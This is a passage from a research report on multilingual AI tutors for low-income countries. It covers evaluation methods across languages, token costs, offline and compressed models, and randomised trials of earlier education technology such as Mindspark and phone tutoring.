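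Other studies suggest that judges are less reliable in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study of five judges in 25 languages, in which agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages, even for judges trained on many languages. Reliability also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. A study described in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.42 on whether a text assumed someone's gender, but only 0.03 on the text's quality.

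### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

Many safety tests label each reply as either safe or unsafe, which works badly when the model hasn't understood the request. A project described in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* gave the multilingual model Tiny Aya harmful requests that mixed two languages, such as Hindi and English, the way many bilingual people do. A two-way label would have counted 96% of the replies as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the requests. In about 30% of cases, it answered in the wrong language, treated the request as something to translate, or wrote nonsense.

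The measured safety gap between languages depends on how a test counts confused replies. If they count as safe, the model looks almost as safe in a language it handles poorly as in English, although it might give harmful help once it understands that language better. If the test counts only refusals, and readers assume that every other reply was harmful, the gap looks far too large, as it would have in Dahir's Somali study. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reporting confused replies separately. They should do the same for harmless questions, because a student who gets nonsense has been neither refused nor helped.

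### Simulated students

The main tests of multilingual tutoring used language models as students. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can reveal faults in the tutor, such as a tendency to give away answers.

The measurements are much weaker evidence about learning. Tonga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of gain ignores partial progress and whether the hint explained the idea. It also does not show what a child would remember the next week.

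A simulated student's weak Telugu can also make the gap in tutoring between languages look larger than it is. In a further experiment, Tonga and colleagues gave the simulated student, Mistral 7B, up to five hints per problem in the language of the problem. Its results improved in most languages, and by more than 70% in Swahili, but not in Telugu. A child who grew up speaking Telugu might have understood the same hints.

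Other differences between simulated and real students make tutors look too good in every language. According to *StudentSim* (2026), a capable model playing a struggling student tends to slip back into fluent, helpful reasoning. The paper also reports that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and which mistakes they make. Teachers have found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. A real twelve-year-old may answer "ok" without understanding, or give up. If tutors handle such students worse in Telugu than in English, a simulation with only attentive students won't show the difference.

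Better simulations of students are possible. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers must specify what the simulated student knows and how it learns. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses 2,000 real conversations between human tutors and students to develop more realistic simulations. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* points out that a simulation good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. For example, one that copies students' mistakes well could be useful for testing whether a tutor diagnoses them but useless for predicting exam results.

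### Tests without a user history

Most tests put each question to a model that knows nothing about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, argue that such tests don't show how a model behaves once it has adapted to someone. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste a set of 13 questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the underlying models without any history.

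The real users got more varied answers than the models gave without a history. When asked to recommend companies, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time to real users. On one medical multiple-choice question, different users received all four possible answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so answers to most factual questions would probably vary less. Some of the difference may also come from other features of the apps.

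A larger test had similar results. It added the past conversations of ten simulated users to 514 knowledge questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one of these users an answer that it never gave in ten attempts without these conversations. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any of its runs without the conversations.

The results from Wang and colleagues mean that a test without user histories cannot find a group of users who are worse off, because it treats everyone who asks the same question as the same person. They did not show that any such group exists. They recommend adding simulated profiles to tests and checking them against data from real users. This matters particularly for a tutor, which may keep notes on a student for a whole school year.

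### A fair test of one tutor in two languages

Suppose an education department in a Telugu-speaking state wants to know whether a mathematics tutor works as well in Telugu as in English. It could design a test that avoids most of these problems.

Local teachers would write the questions, half in Telugu and half in English, using mistakes their students have made. Other teachers would then translate each question into the other language, so that neither language is always the translated one. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's procedure, two people who did not write a question answer it, and the researchers drop it if either answer doesn't match the expected one. Here, two teachers would check each question this way in each language. Questions on local history would need a separate test.

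Each question would lead to a conversation of at least four turns. A fluent speaker would play the student, following instructions on a card, such as "You add the tops and the bottoms of fractions, and you don't change your mind until the tutor gives you a reason." The card would be the same in both languages. Half of the conversations would start with notes about the student in the tutor's memory, and these notes would also match across the languages.

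Two native-speaking teachers would grade each conversation separately, and a third would settle disagreements. A tutor would pass if everything it said was true, it found the mistake, it didn't give away the answer, and a student of that age could follow it. Graders in one language might be stricter than those in the other, so bilingual teachers should also grade a sample from both. The department could use a model judge to save money later, but only after comparing its grades with the teachers' in each language, on a sample that includes plenty of failed conversations.

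The number of questions depends on how often the tutor passes in one language but fails in the other. If *d* is the share of questions where this happens and *g* is the gap to detect, the number of matched questions needed is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table shows the result for a gap of five points.

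| Passes only in English | Passes only in Telugu | Matched questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 314 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 784 |

The middle row, with 470 matched questions, is a reasonable starting point. It would fit a tutor that passes 90% of the time in English and 85% in Telugu. Without matched questions, the same test would need about 680 in each language. Gupta and colleagues ran 200 tutoring conversations per language. With that many matched questions, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more. The 470 questions should also be separate problems, because five versions of one problem provide less information than five different ones.

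This would require 940 conversations and 1,880 gradings. At five minutes each, the gradings would take the teachers about 157 hours, which a state education department could afford to pay for.

Refusals need a separate test, for which the department could write 300 harmful requests and 300 similar but harmless ones, again in both languages. Graders would label each reply as harmful help, a refusal, a useful answer or confused. If none of the 300 harmful requests in a language produced harmful help, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The 300 harmless requests would be enough to detect a five-point gap in over-refusal if the tutor refused about 2% of them only in English and 7% only in Telugu. Messages from students in distress should form another set, with a counsellor among the graders.

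If the test finds no significant gap, the department still has to check how large a gap it could have missed. With 470 matched questions and the middle row's assumptions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. A measured gap of one point would be evidence against a true gap of five points, but a measured gap of three would not.

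## Weak connections, shared devices and the price of a lesson

Two schools that choose the same AI tutor can get different services. A school with a small budget may choose a cheaper model, and a school with no internet connection can only use a model that fits on its own devices. The language of the lesson also affects the price, because companies charge by the token and the same lesson takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

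### Who is online

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 76% of people use the internet, with rates of 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones. The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider, at 93% compared with 32%. Internet use is lowest in the rural areas of poor countries, at 14% in 2025, about a third of the urban rate in the same countries (ITU, 2025). Across Africa, it was 55% in urban areas and 21% in rural ones, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*.

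Most people who are offline live within reach of a signal, since 3G or better now covers 97% of the world's population. The main exception is rural areas of low-income countries, where nearly 30% of people had no way to connect in 2024, according to ITU's *Facts and Figures* (2024). Elsewhere, cost is a large part of the problem. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of national income per head in the median country, but 6.1% in the least developed countries, three times the widely used target of 2%. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

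These figures cover people, not schools. A school may have a connection that no family nearby can afford, or be offline in a town where most people own smartphones, so a ministry would have to survey its classrooms before choosing an AI tutor.

### Why the same sentence takes more tokens

A tokeniser is the part of a model that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample. Common English words end up as single tokens. An English letter takes one byte and a Telugu letter takes three, so a five-letter Telugu word starts out as 15 bytes. If the sample contained little Telugu, many of those bytes remain separate tokens.

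*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every token in the English version. GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. Sarvam is an Indian company.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
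| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4o greatly reduced the penalty for Telugu compared with GPT-4's, but slightly increased it for Santali. Many students type in Latin letters, but this no longer helps much. It reduced the number of tokens for Telugu by 75% with GPT-4's tokeniser, but by only 10% with GPT-4o's.

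African languages show a similar range. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports ratios for GPT-5's tokeniser from 1.35 for Hausa and 1.54 for Swahili to 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a West African script. However, these ratios compare tokens per word, which exaggerates the penalty for languages that pack a lot of meaning into each word. Suppose a ten-word English sentence takes six words in Zulu. At Somide's rates of 1.22 tokens per English word and 2.75 per Zulu word, the sentence takes 12.2 tokens in English and 16.5 in Zulu. The Zulu version needs 35% more tokens, even though Zulu uses 126% more tokens per word. Comparing tokenisers on a single language avoids this problem. Google's Gemma 4 needs 3.04 tokens per Amharic word and GPT-5 needs 8.97, so the choice of model makes a threefold difference.

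Token counts may be a poor guide to how well a model performs in a language, but the evidence is mixed. Somide found no significant relationship between token ratios and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Accuracy was only 37% in Wolof, which has a low ratio (1.52), but 59% in Amharic, which has by far the highest ratio of the 15. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), however, cites an earlier study of 16 African languages in which accuracy fell as words took more tokens.

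### The price of a lesson

A chat model stores nothing between messages, so the tutor's software normally resends the whole conversation each time the student writes. Most of the tokens sent in a long lesson therefore repeat earlier messages.

Suppose a lesson has 20 exchanges. In English, the student writes 30 tokens in each exchange and the tutor replies with 120. The developer's hidden instructions take 600 tokens and stay in English whatever language the student uses. If *P* is the language's token ratio from the table above, the model reads 12,000 + 29,100*P* tokens over the lesson and writes 2,400*P*.

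Arimbur and colleagues list OpenAI's November 2026 prices for GPT-5 mini as $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. The next table applies those prices to 100 lessons, roughly a school year. It also shows how long the model takes to write one reply at an assumed 60 tokens per second, and how many exchanges fit into 3,000 tokens.

| Language | Cost of 100 lessons | Time to write a reply | Exchanges in 3,000 tokens |
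|---|---|---|---|
| English | $1.51 | 2 seconds | 20 |
| Hindi | $2.20 | 3 seconds | 12 |
| Telugu | $2.64 | 4 seconds | 10 |
| Odia | $6.35 | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Santali | $16.87 | 27 seconds | 1 |

Discounts for repeated text would lower these costs, and any working the model writes before its reply would raise them.

With the mini version of GPT-5, a year of lessons costs only $1.13 more per student in Telugu than in English, but the language difference can still decide which model a school uses. The full GPT-5 costs five times as much as the mini version, or $7.54 per student in English and $13.21 in Telugu. A school with a yearly budget of $10 per student could afford the full model in English but not in Telugu. Its Telugu-speaking students would then get a weaker tutor because of the tokeniser, even if the full model taught equally well in both languages.

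The last column matters when a developer saves money by sending the model only the latest part of the conversation, or runs a small model with little memory. After four exchanges in Odia, such a tutor would have lost the start of the lesson, perhaps including the mistake it was correcting. A leading model can accept far more than 3,000 tokens, so a whole lesson would fit in any of these languages if the developer paid to send all of it.

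These delays are calculated, but Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani measured one directly. When they asked Qwen3-32B for step-by-step working on grade-school problems, it took about 5.7 seconds in English and 7.6 in Luxembourgish. How much of the delay a student notices depends on the software, because a web app can show each word as the model writes it, while a messaging service usually delivers the whole reply at once.

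### Ways to reach a student

A tutor can reach students through a web app, a messaging service, a phone call, or a model that runs on a device in the school. Cheaper or more robust methods tend to leave out more of the tutor's features.

| Method | What it needs | What students may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Web app | Smartphone, tablet or laptop, a steady connection and frequent charging | Little, until the connection drops |
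| WhatsApp | A cheap phone that runs the app, and a small amount of data | Interactive diagrams, easy entry of equations, long replies |
| Text message | Any phone with a signal, and a fee per message | All images, and most long explanations |
| Voice call | Any phone with a signal, and a fee per minute | Images, written working, and a record to reread |
| Offline model | A device with several gigabytes of free memory, and more power | The strongest models, quick updates and live monitoring |

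The best-documented example is Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how schools in Ghana used it. Students got a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher nearby to fix technical problems. Rori has more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A student who struggles gets a hint, then a worked solution. This format suits a small screen, and students lose little if the connection drops halfway. Henkel and colleagues put the extra cost at about $5 per student a year, which is less than the model alone would cost in Odia in the example above.

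All the text in the 20-exchange lesson would come to well under a megabyte in any of the five languages, but a single photo of a student's working can be larger than that. A student on a limited data plan may therefore have to type out a geometry problem that a student with a better connection could photograph.

Plain text messages work on even simpler phones, and Henkel and colleagues mention a Kenyan service, M-Shule, that teaches English, Kiswahili and mathematics this way. But a standard text message holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet and usually only 70 in scripts such as Telugu or Amharic. A single letter outside the basic set, such as the Yoruba ẹ, reduces the limit for the whole message to 70. A 300-character hint therefore takes two messages in English and five in Yoruba, and the sender pays for each.

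A voice call needs no data connection or reading skills, so it could help younger children. But it depends on speech recognition, which makes many more errors in most African languages than in English, and phone lines reduce sound quality. The student also has to remember the problem while working on it.

An offline model works without a signal and has no charge per token. But the developer can't see the conversations, so no one outside the school will learn that a student has written about self-harm, or that the tutor has been teaching a wrong method for weeks. Corrections have to wait until someone updates the device.

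Sharing a device causes problems with any of these methods. If 40 students share six tablets, each gets nine minutes in an hour-long lesson. Students who share a WhatsApp account can read each other's messages, and a tutor with memory may treat them as a single student. Giving each student a short code would keep their notes separate and let the school identify who sent a worrying message.

### What shrinking a model does to other languages

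To run a model on a cheap device, developers choose a small model and usually compress it. The main method is quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers, called parameters, less precisely. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 before and after 4-bit compression. The questions covered many academic subjects, each with ten answer options, so guessing would score 10%. The table shows the larger of the two sizes tested for each model.

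| Language | Gemma 4 E4B | Compressed | Qwen 3.5 4B | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.5% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Arabic | 48.6% | 37.2% | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Hindi | 56.8% | 52.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Swahili | 49.2% | 42.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Yoruba | 23.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Most of the gap between languages existed before compression. Gemma was 42.5 points worse in Yoruba than in English, and compression widened that gap by only half a point. In Arabic, however, compression widened the gap by seven points, and Qwen lost seven points in Swahili but none in English.

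Similar losses in points can also mean very different losses of ability. Compression lowered Gemma's English score by 4.3 points, which was 8% of its 55.5-point margin above guessing. It lowered the Yoruba score by 4.8 points, which was 37% of a 13-point margin.

Qwen scored worse than guessing in Hindi and Yoruba because it often failed to give a valid answer. Soualhi had turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, and leaving it on might have made some of these answers valid. A developer who compared the two models only in English would slightly prefer Qwen, which would leave Hindi speakers with a tutor that could hardly answer.

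Other studies disagree about how unevenly 4-bit compression affects languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) cites 2024 research in which low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts were harmed most. But *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) found that older models kept their accuracy in Arabic, English and Indian languages at both 4 and 8 bits. Another 2025 paper is titled *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. The models and compression methods differ, so both results may be right.

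The gap between languages is clearer under stronger compression. Thomas (2026, *Language-Conditional Dequantization*) compressed models of about 3 billion parameters to 3 bits and found that their ability to predict text worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. A small correction for each language, which took under 20 minutes to train, recovered 70% to 83% of that loss in non-Latin scripts. It recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on test questions, a measure closer to what a student would notice.

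Compression can also weaken safeguards. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models with harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after compression with one common 4-bit method.

| Model | English | Compressed | Korean | Compressed | Arabic | Compressed |
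|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.9% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 43.9% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 78.7% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 31.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 74.5% | 81.4% | 72.3% |

All three models lost more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English, and a developer who checked only the English replies from Gemma or Qwen would have seen no problem. Losses were mostly small with 8-bit methods. The researchers counted irrelevant and nonsensical replies separately from safe ones, so some of the lost safety may come from confused replies rather than harmful ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither Korean nor Arabic is a low-resource language.

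Al Hakim and colleagues also found that they could repair a compressed model by leaving the parameters that matter most for fairness and safety uncompressed. With a different 4-bit method, this raised Llama's share of safe replies in Arabic from 24.7% to 89.1%, far above the original model's. But 60% of the repaired model's parameters stayed at 16 bits, so the average was about 11 bits per parameter. At that average, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 11 gigabytes instead of 4, too much for the cheap devices that made compression necessary.

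Offline students can therefore get a weaker tutor for two reasons. They get a small model, and small models tend to have the largest performance gaps between languages. Compression then reduces the model's performance a little further, and in some languages a lot further.

### Whether cheaper and better models will solve the problem

Many people expect these problems to disappear as prices fall and small models improve. The evidence for this is strongest for token prices. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service chatbot with 100,000 conversations. In Odia, it would cost about 283,600 rupees on GPT-4o but 5,100 on Sarvam 105B, less than the 9,400 rupees for English on GPT-5 mini. They did not compare the quality of the answers, so a school would still have to check that the cheaper model can teach.

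New tokenisers don't help every language, though. For text in N'Ko, ten of the eleven tokenisers that Somide tested, including several with very large vocabularies, had ratios between 8.6 and 8.9. Only Qwen 3 did better, at 6.0. Including enough text in the script when building the tokeniser does help, but developers have little commercial reason to do so for a script with few paying users.

Cheaper models also do little about the cost of getting online. In a country with an income of $1,000 per head, a data plan at 6.1% of income costs $61 a year. The 100 lessons in Telugu cost $2.64, so a free model would cut the total of $63.64 by 4%. The price of the model is a small part of what a family would pay, even though a student who only sends text could manage with much less data than the plan includes, and a school could share one connection among many students.

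Internet access is spreading much more slowly than AI models are improving. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) reports that the ratio of urban to rural internet use fell from 1.6 to 1.5 in four years. At that pace, urban and rural use would be equal in about another 20 years. The 2026 estimates imply a ratio of 1.3, but ITU also revised its figures for earlier years, so part of the apparent progress may come from the revision.

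Small models are improving quickly, and some of the gains have reached lower-resource languages. In one generation, the Yoruba score of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 53% to 87% of its English score. But Haiku runs on Anthropic's servers, and the models that fit on a cheap device are much further behind. Before compression, Gemma 4 E4B's score in Yoruba was 35% of its score in English, on a harder test than Haiku's. An offline tutor may soon be good enough in English, and later in Hindi or Swahili, while still unusable in Yoruba.

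Bannier (2026), in *Mauritian AI tutor eyes SA classrooms*, reports that the telecoms company Cassava hopes to bring a tutor called myt Learn to South Africa before adapting every subject and language, perhaps starting with mathematics, English and science. Cassava's regional chief executive argues that waiting for perfection would deny people the benefits. That is reasonable for students who already learn in English, but versions in other languages won't necessarily follow. The tutor speaks Mauritian Creole because its developer, Mauritius Telecom, paid for the work itself and, lacking recordings, used AI to generate speech from dictionary entries.

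## What earlier education technology did in poor countries

Governments and charities put computers, software and telephone lessons into poor schools long before AI tutors existed, and researchers tested many of these programmes in randomised trials. Laptops alone had almost no effect on test scores. Software and phone calls often raised scores, mostly when the teaching matched each student's current level and an adult made sure the lesson took place.

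### Laptops without lessons

In 2005, a team at the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child, a project that promised a $100 laptop for children in poor countries. Governments paid about $200 each, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024). Peru received 902,000 laptops, more than any other country. They came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books but no internet access. The government gave solar panels to schools without electricity.

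Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, evaluated the programme in 318 rural primary schools after 15 months. In schools that got the laptops, the number of computers per student rose from 0.12 to 1.18 and students used them a good deal, but mathematics and language scores did not improve.

Because teachers might have needed more time to learn to use the laptops, a later study followed 531 other rural schools for ten years. The government had randomly chosen 296 of them to receive laptops. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear change in second-grade scores over time and rules out a gain of more than 0.05 SD. Students in the schools chosen for laptops were no more likely to finish school or enrol at university, and the share of primary students who moved up a grade each year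 fell by one percentage point. J-PAL's summary that students ended up marginally worse off is a little stronger than the final results, which show no significant effect on scores or on finishing school.

Some comparison schools later received laptops too, which could have hidden a benefit. But the results were the same for older students, who were in school when the difference in access was larger.

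A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 suggests why so little changed. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training. Those in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely than other teachers to have had some, but their digital skills were no better, and they used computers in class only slightly more. Students became much better at using that laptop, but no better at using the internet or on tests of reasoning and memory.

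### Software that starts where the student is

Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, gives each student a diagnostic test and chooses exercises to match the result. It adjusts the exercises after every activity, drawing on a bank of more than 45,000 questions. It also identifies patterns in students' mistakes, because two students at the same level may need different help. For example, one may think that 0.15 is larger than 0.5, while another can't line up the decimal points.

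Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education*, tested the software with 619 students from government middle schools in Delhi. About half won a voucher for free lessons at an after-school centre, which normally charged 200 rupees ($3) a month. The centres offered 90-minute sessions six days a week, with 45 minutes on the software and 45 in a group of 12 to 15 students with a teaching assistant, who mostly helped with homework and exam preparation.

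After four and a half months, voucher winners were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi, according to the final figures in *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025). These are intent-to-treat effects, and winners attended only 58% of the time on average.

The trial tested software, small groups and extra time together, so it cannot separate their effects. But another programme in Delhi gave middle-school students after-school group tutoring for longer, without the software, and had no effect on their scores. The software therefore probably produced most of the gain.

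Matching the level matters in these schools because students are far behind the textbook. In the Delhi sample, the average sixth-grader was about 2.5 grades behind the curriculum in mathematics and the average ninth-grader 4.5 grades behind, so the ninth-graders knew only about one more year of mathematics than the sixth-graders. Students in the same grade typically spanned five or six grade levels. A teacher who follows the eighth-grade textbook may be explaining equations to a class in which some students can't divide and a few are ready for the lesson.

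Students in the bottom third of each grade made almost no measurable progress over the school year without Mindspark. They gained about as much from it as stronger students did. That gain was far larger relative to what they would otherwise have learned, but it did not narrow the gap between weak and strong students.

School exams can fail to show such gains. In mathematics, where students were furthest behind, voucher winners improved only on questions below their grade level, and their school marks did not rise. They were less far behind in Hindi, so the software gave them some work at grade level, and their Hindi marks improved. A ministry that checks only the eighth-grade exam could likewise judge an AI tutor useless even if the tutor had taught a 13-year-old to divide.

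### Moving Mindspark into the school day

After-school centres were too expensive to reach most students, so Muralidharan and Singh tested a version inside government schools in Rajasthan, India. It replaced between a quarter and half of the weekly mathematics and Hindi lessons. The regular teacher was expected to come to the computer lab, a locally hired assistant kept the machines working, and students shared computers when there were too few.

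The trial compared 40 schools using Mindspark, with about 6,500 students, to 40 schools without it. After 18 months, students with Mindspark were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The gains were smaller than in Delhi and took longer, but each unit of learning cost half as much. Gains were similar for boys and girls, richer and poorer students, and weaker and stronger ones. School exam results did not change significantly, even though students had lost many of their ordinary lessons.

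To save money in the third year, the programme shared each lab assistant among three or four schools. Students then spent less time on the software and gained less. Each hour of use was still associated with about the same gain as before, though this comparison was not randomised. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that use recovered after the people running the programme noticed the fall and worked with the schools. Mindspark now operates in more than 2,200 government schools.

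### Tutoring by telephone

When schools closed in 2020, Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng (2020), in *School's Out*, randomly assigned families in Botswana to receive text messages with mathematics problems, the same messages plus a phone call from a tutor, or nothing. The trial covered 4,500 families, according to ICTworks, a technology and development site. Texts and calls together raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations, while J-PAL's *Limiting Learning Loss using Phone-based Programming during Covid-19 in Botswana* reports no gain from texts alone.

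Trials followed in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*, *Nature*, September 2026). A tutor called each week for 20 minutes, usually for eight weeks. The tutor regularly checked what the child could do, then taught the next step, such as subtraction to a child who could already add. On average, calls and texts together raised scores by 0.32 SD, compared with 0.08 SD for texts alone.

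The effects differed widely between countries. The table uses an earlier analysis of the same trials, published by Youth Impact, an education organisation based in Botswana.

| Country | Texts only | Calls and texts |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 0.02 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Kenya | −0.02 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Nepal | 0.05 SD | 0.14 SD |
| India (Telangana) | – | 0.21 SD |
| Philippines | 0.09 SD | 0.45 SD |
| Uganda | 0.21 SD | 0.89 SD |

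The largest effects came from the countries with the longest school closures. In Uganda, the share of fourth-graders in the comparison group who could divide fell from about 17% to 10% during the trial. Among those who got calls, 48% could divide at the end. Most of these children had little other teaching, so the same calls would probably add less during an ordinary school term.

Tutors also got better at choosing the right level. They matched the lesson to the child 51% of the time in Nepal and 82% in Uganda, the last trial. Angrist and colleagues think this partly explains the larger effects, but the length of school closures also changed, so the trials can't separate the two.

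A trial in Sierra Leone supports their explanation. In *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023) studied 4,399 primary students whose teachers followed a script based on that week's radio lessons. The calls did not affect mathematics or language scores. The lack of matching is one possible reason, but a third of the children who got calls never listened to the radio lessons, and government teachers made only 41% of the planned calls. The researchers also wondered whether primary teachers were less skilled at phone tutoring than the charity staff and university students in the successful trials.

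The later trials make that last explanation less likely. In Nepal and the Philippines, Angrist and colleagues randomly assigned some families to government teachers and others to instructors from non-governmental organisations. They counted how many of the four arithmetic operations each child had mastered. Government teachers raised that number by 0.40 and the other instructors by 0.30, a difference that could be due to chance. In Nepal, the researchers also picked the callers at random from 301 eligible teachers, so the result there does not depend on unusually keen ones. The Nepali teachers who made calls were more likely to say afterwards that they adjusted their feedback to each student's level.

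### The price an AI tutor has to beat

The five-country phone tutoring programme cost about $11 per child and offered each family up to 160 minutes with a human tutor, usually on a phone the family already had. A $200 laptop costs about as much as tutoring 18 children this way.

Dividing 0.321 SD by $11 gives about 0.029 SD per dollar. An AI tutor that costs a total of *c* dollars per student would have to raise scores by 0.029*c* SD to be equally cost-effective. The table also shows the target if phone tutoring had only its Kenyan effect of 0.09 SD at the same price. That effect may be closer to what phone tutoring would achieve in normal times.

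| Total cost per student | Gain needed to match the five-country average | Gain needed to match Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.06 SD | 0.02 SD |
| $5 | 0.15 SD | 0.04 SD |
| $11 | 0.32 SD | 0.09 SD |
| $25 | 0.73 SD | 0.20 SD |

An AI tutor can be cheap enough. A hundred text lessons in Telugu cost $2.64 in the previous section's example, and the WhatsApp tutor Rori costs about $5 a year. But the total cost also includes devices, data and any adult supervision. A $200 tablet that one student uses for five years adds $40 a year, and at that price no programme described here would be as cost-effective as phone tutoring. If ten students share the tablet, it adds $4 per student a year.

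The comparison also depends on language. A local teacher who speaks Santali needn't cost more to hire than one who speaks Hindi, but the same hundred AI lessons cost almost eight times as much in Santali ($16.87) as in Hindi, and may be much worse. Human tutoring is limited by the supply of good tutors, and Muralidharan and Singh also doubt that parents would stay as engaged once schools reopened. An AI tutor could therefore be worth having even if it produced slightly less learning per dollar, provided it reached students who had no other tutor available.

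### Learning in a language the child speaks

Many AI tutors work best in English or French, which are also the teaching languages of many African schools. Comparing students taught in different languages gives only weak evidence of whether the language matters, because their schools and families differ in other ways. Randomised trials of reading programmes give better evidence, though almost all of it is about young children with human teachers.

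The clearest results come from two similar programmes in South African government schools, one meant to improve how children were taught to read in their home language, the other in English. Mohohlwane and Taylor (2023), in *Reading Skills Transfer Best from Home Language to a Second Language*, found that the home-language programme also improved children's reading in English, but the English programme made weaker students worse at reading their home language. They conclude that children best learn to decode, or turn letters into sounds, in the language they already speak, even if the school's main aim is good English.

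In Kenya, reading skills did not transfer in this way. Two groups of schools used the same teaching methods and taught reading in English and Kiswahili, but only one also taught it in the mother tongue. *Implementing Mother Tongue Instruction in the Real World* (Piper, Zuilkowski and Ong’ele, 2016) reports gains of 0.3 to 0.6 SD in mother-tongue reading. But *Examining the secondary effects of mother-tongue literacy instruction in Kenya* found that the mother-tongue lessons brought no extra benefit in English or Kiswahili. Many teachers did not speak the local language, and some communities resisted the programme, which may have weakened it.

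A reform in Ethiopia provides larger-scale evidence, though without random assignment. Ramachandran (2017), in *Language use in education and human capital formation*, estimates that schooling in the mother tongue made people 40% more likely to be able to read a whole sentence.

CEDIL's *Teaching children in the language they understand best improves their reading skills*, a review that included 11 randomised trials, found clear gains in mother-tongue reading and some evidence of gains in English or other later languages. The evidence did not show whether students were still ahead after their schools switched to the second language. Mother-tongue programmes can also fail. Muralidharan and Singh cite a very effective mother-tongue reading programme whose cheaper version did serious harm.

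For a six-year-old who speaks Zulu at home, an English-only reading tutor is therefore a poor choice, and could do harm if it took time away from learning to read Zulu. A Zulu tutor would be better if its Zulu was good. A tutor in the children's language might even help where the teacher does not speak that language, as often happened in Kenya.

The evidence applies much less to a 15-year-old who has studied mathematics in English for eight years and will take the exam in English. That student may learn more from a fluent English tutor than from a clumsy one in Zulu. None of these trials compared the two, so a developer would have to test both.

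### What should carry over to AI tutors

According to J-PAL, software matched to students' level works consistently when it adds to classroom teaching but has mixed results when it replaces that teaching. The table lists the main trials, along with some others that complicate this rule.

| Programme | Place in the school day | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mindspark, Delhi | After school | +0.37 SD |
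| Mindspark, Rajasthan | Replaced some lessons | +0.22 SD |
| Khan Academy, Brazil | Replaced some lessons | None clear |
| Blended teaching, Haryana | Part of ordinary lessons | −0.15 SD |
| Practice software, Indian private schools | Extra practice | None on average, +0.14 SD for weak students |

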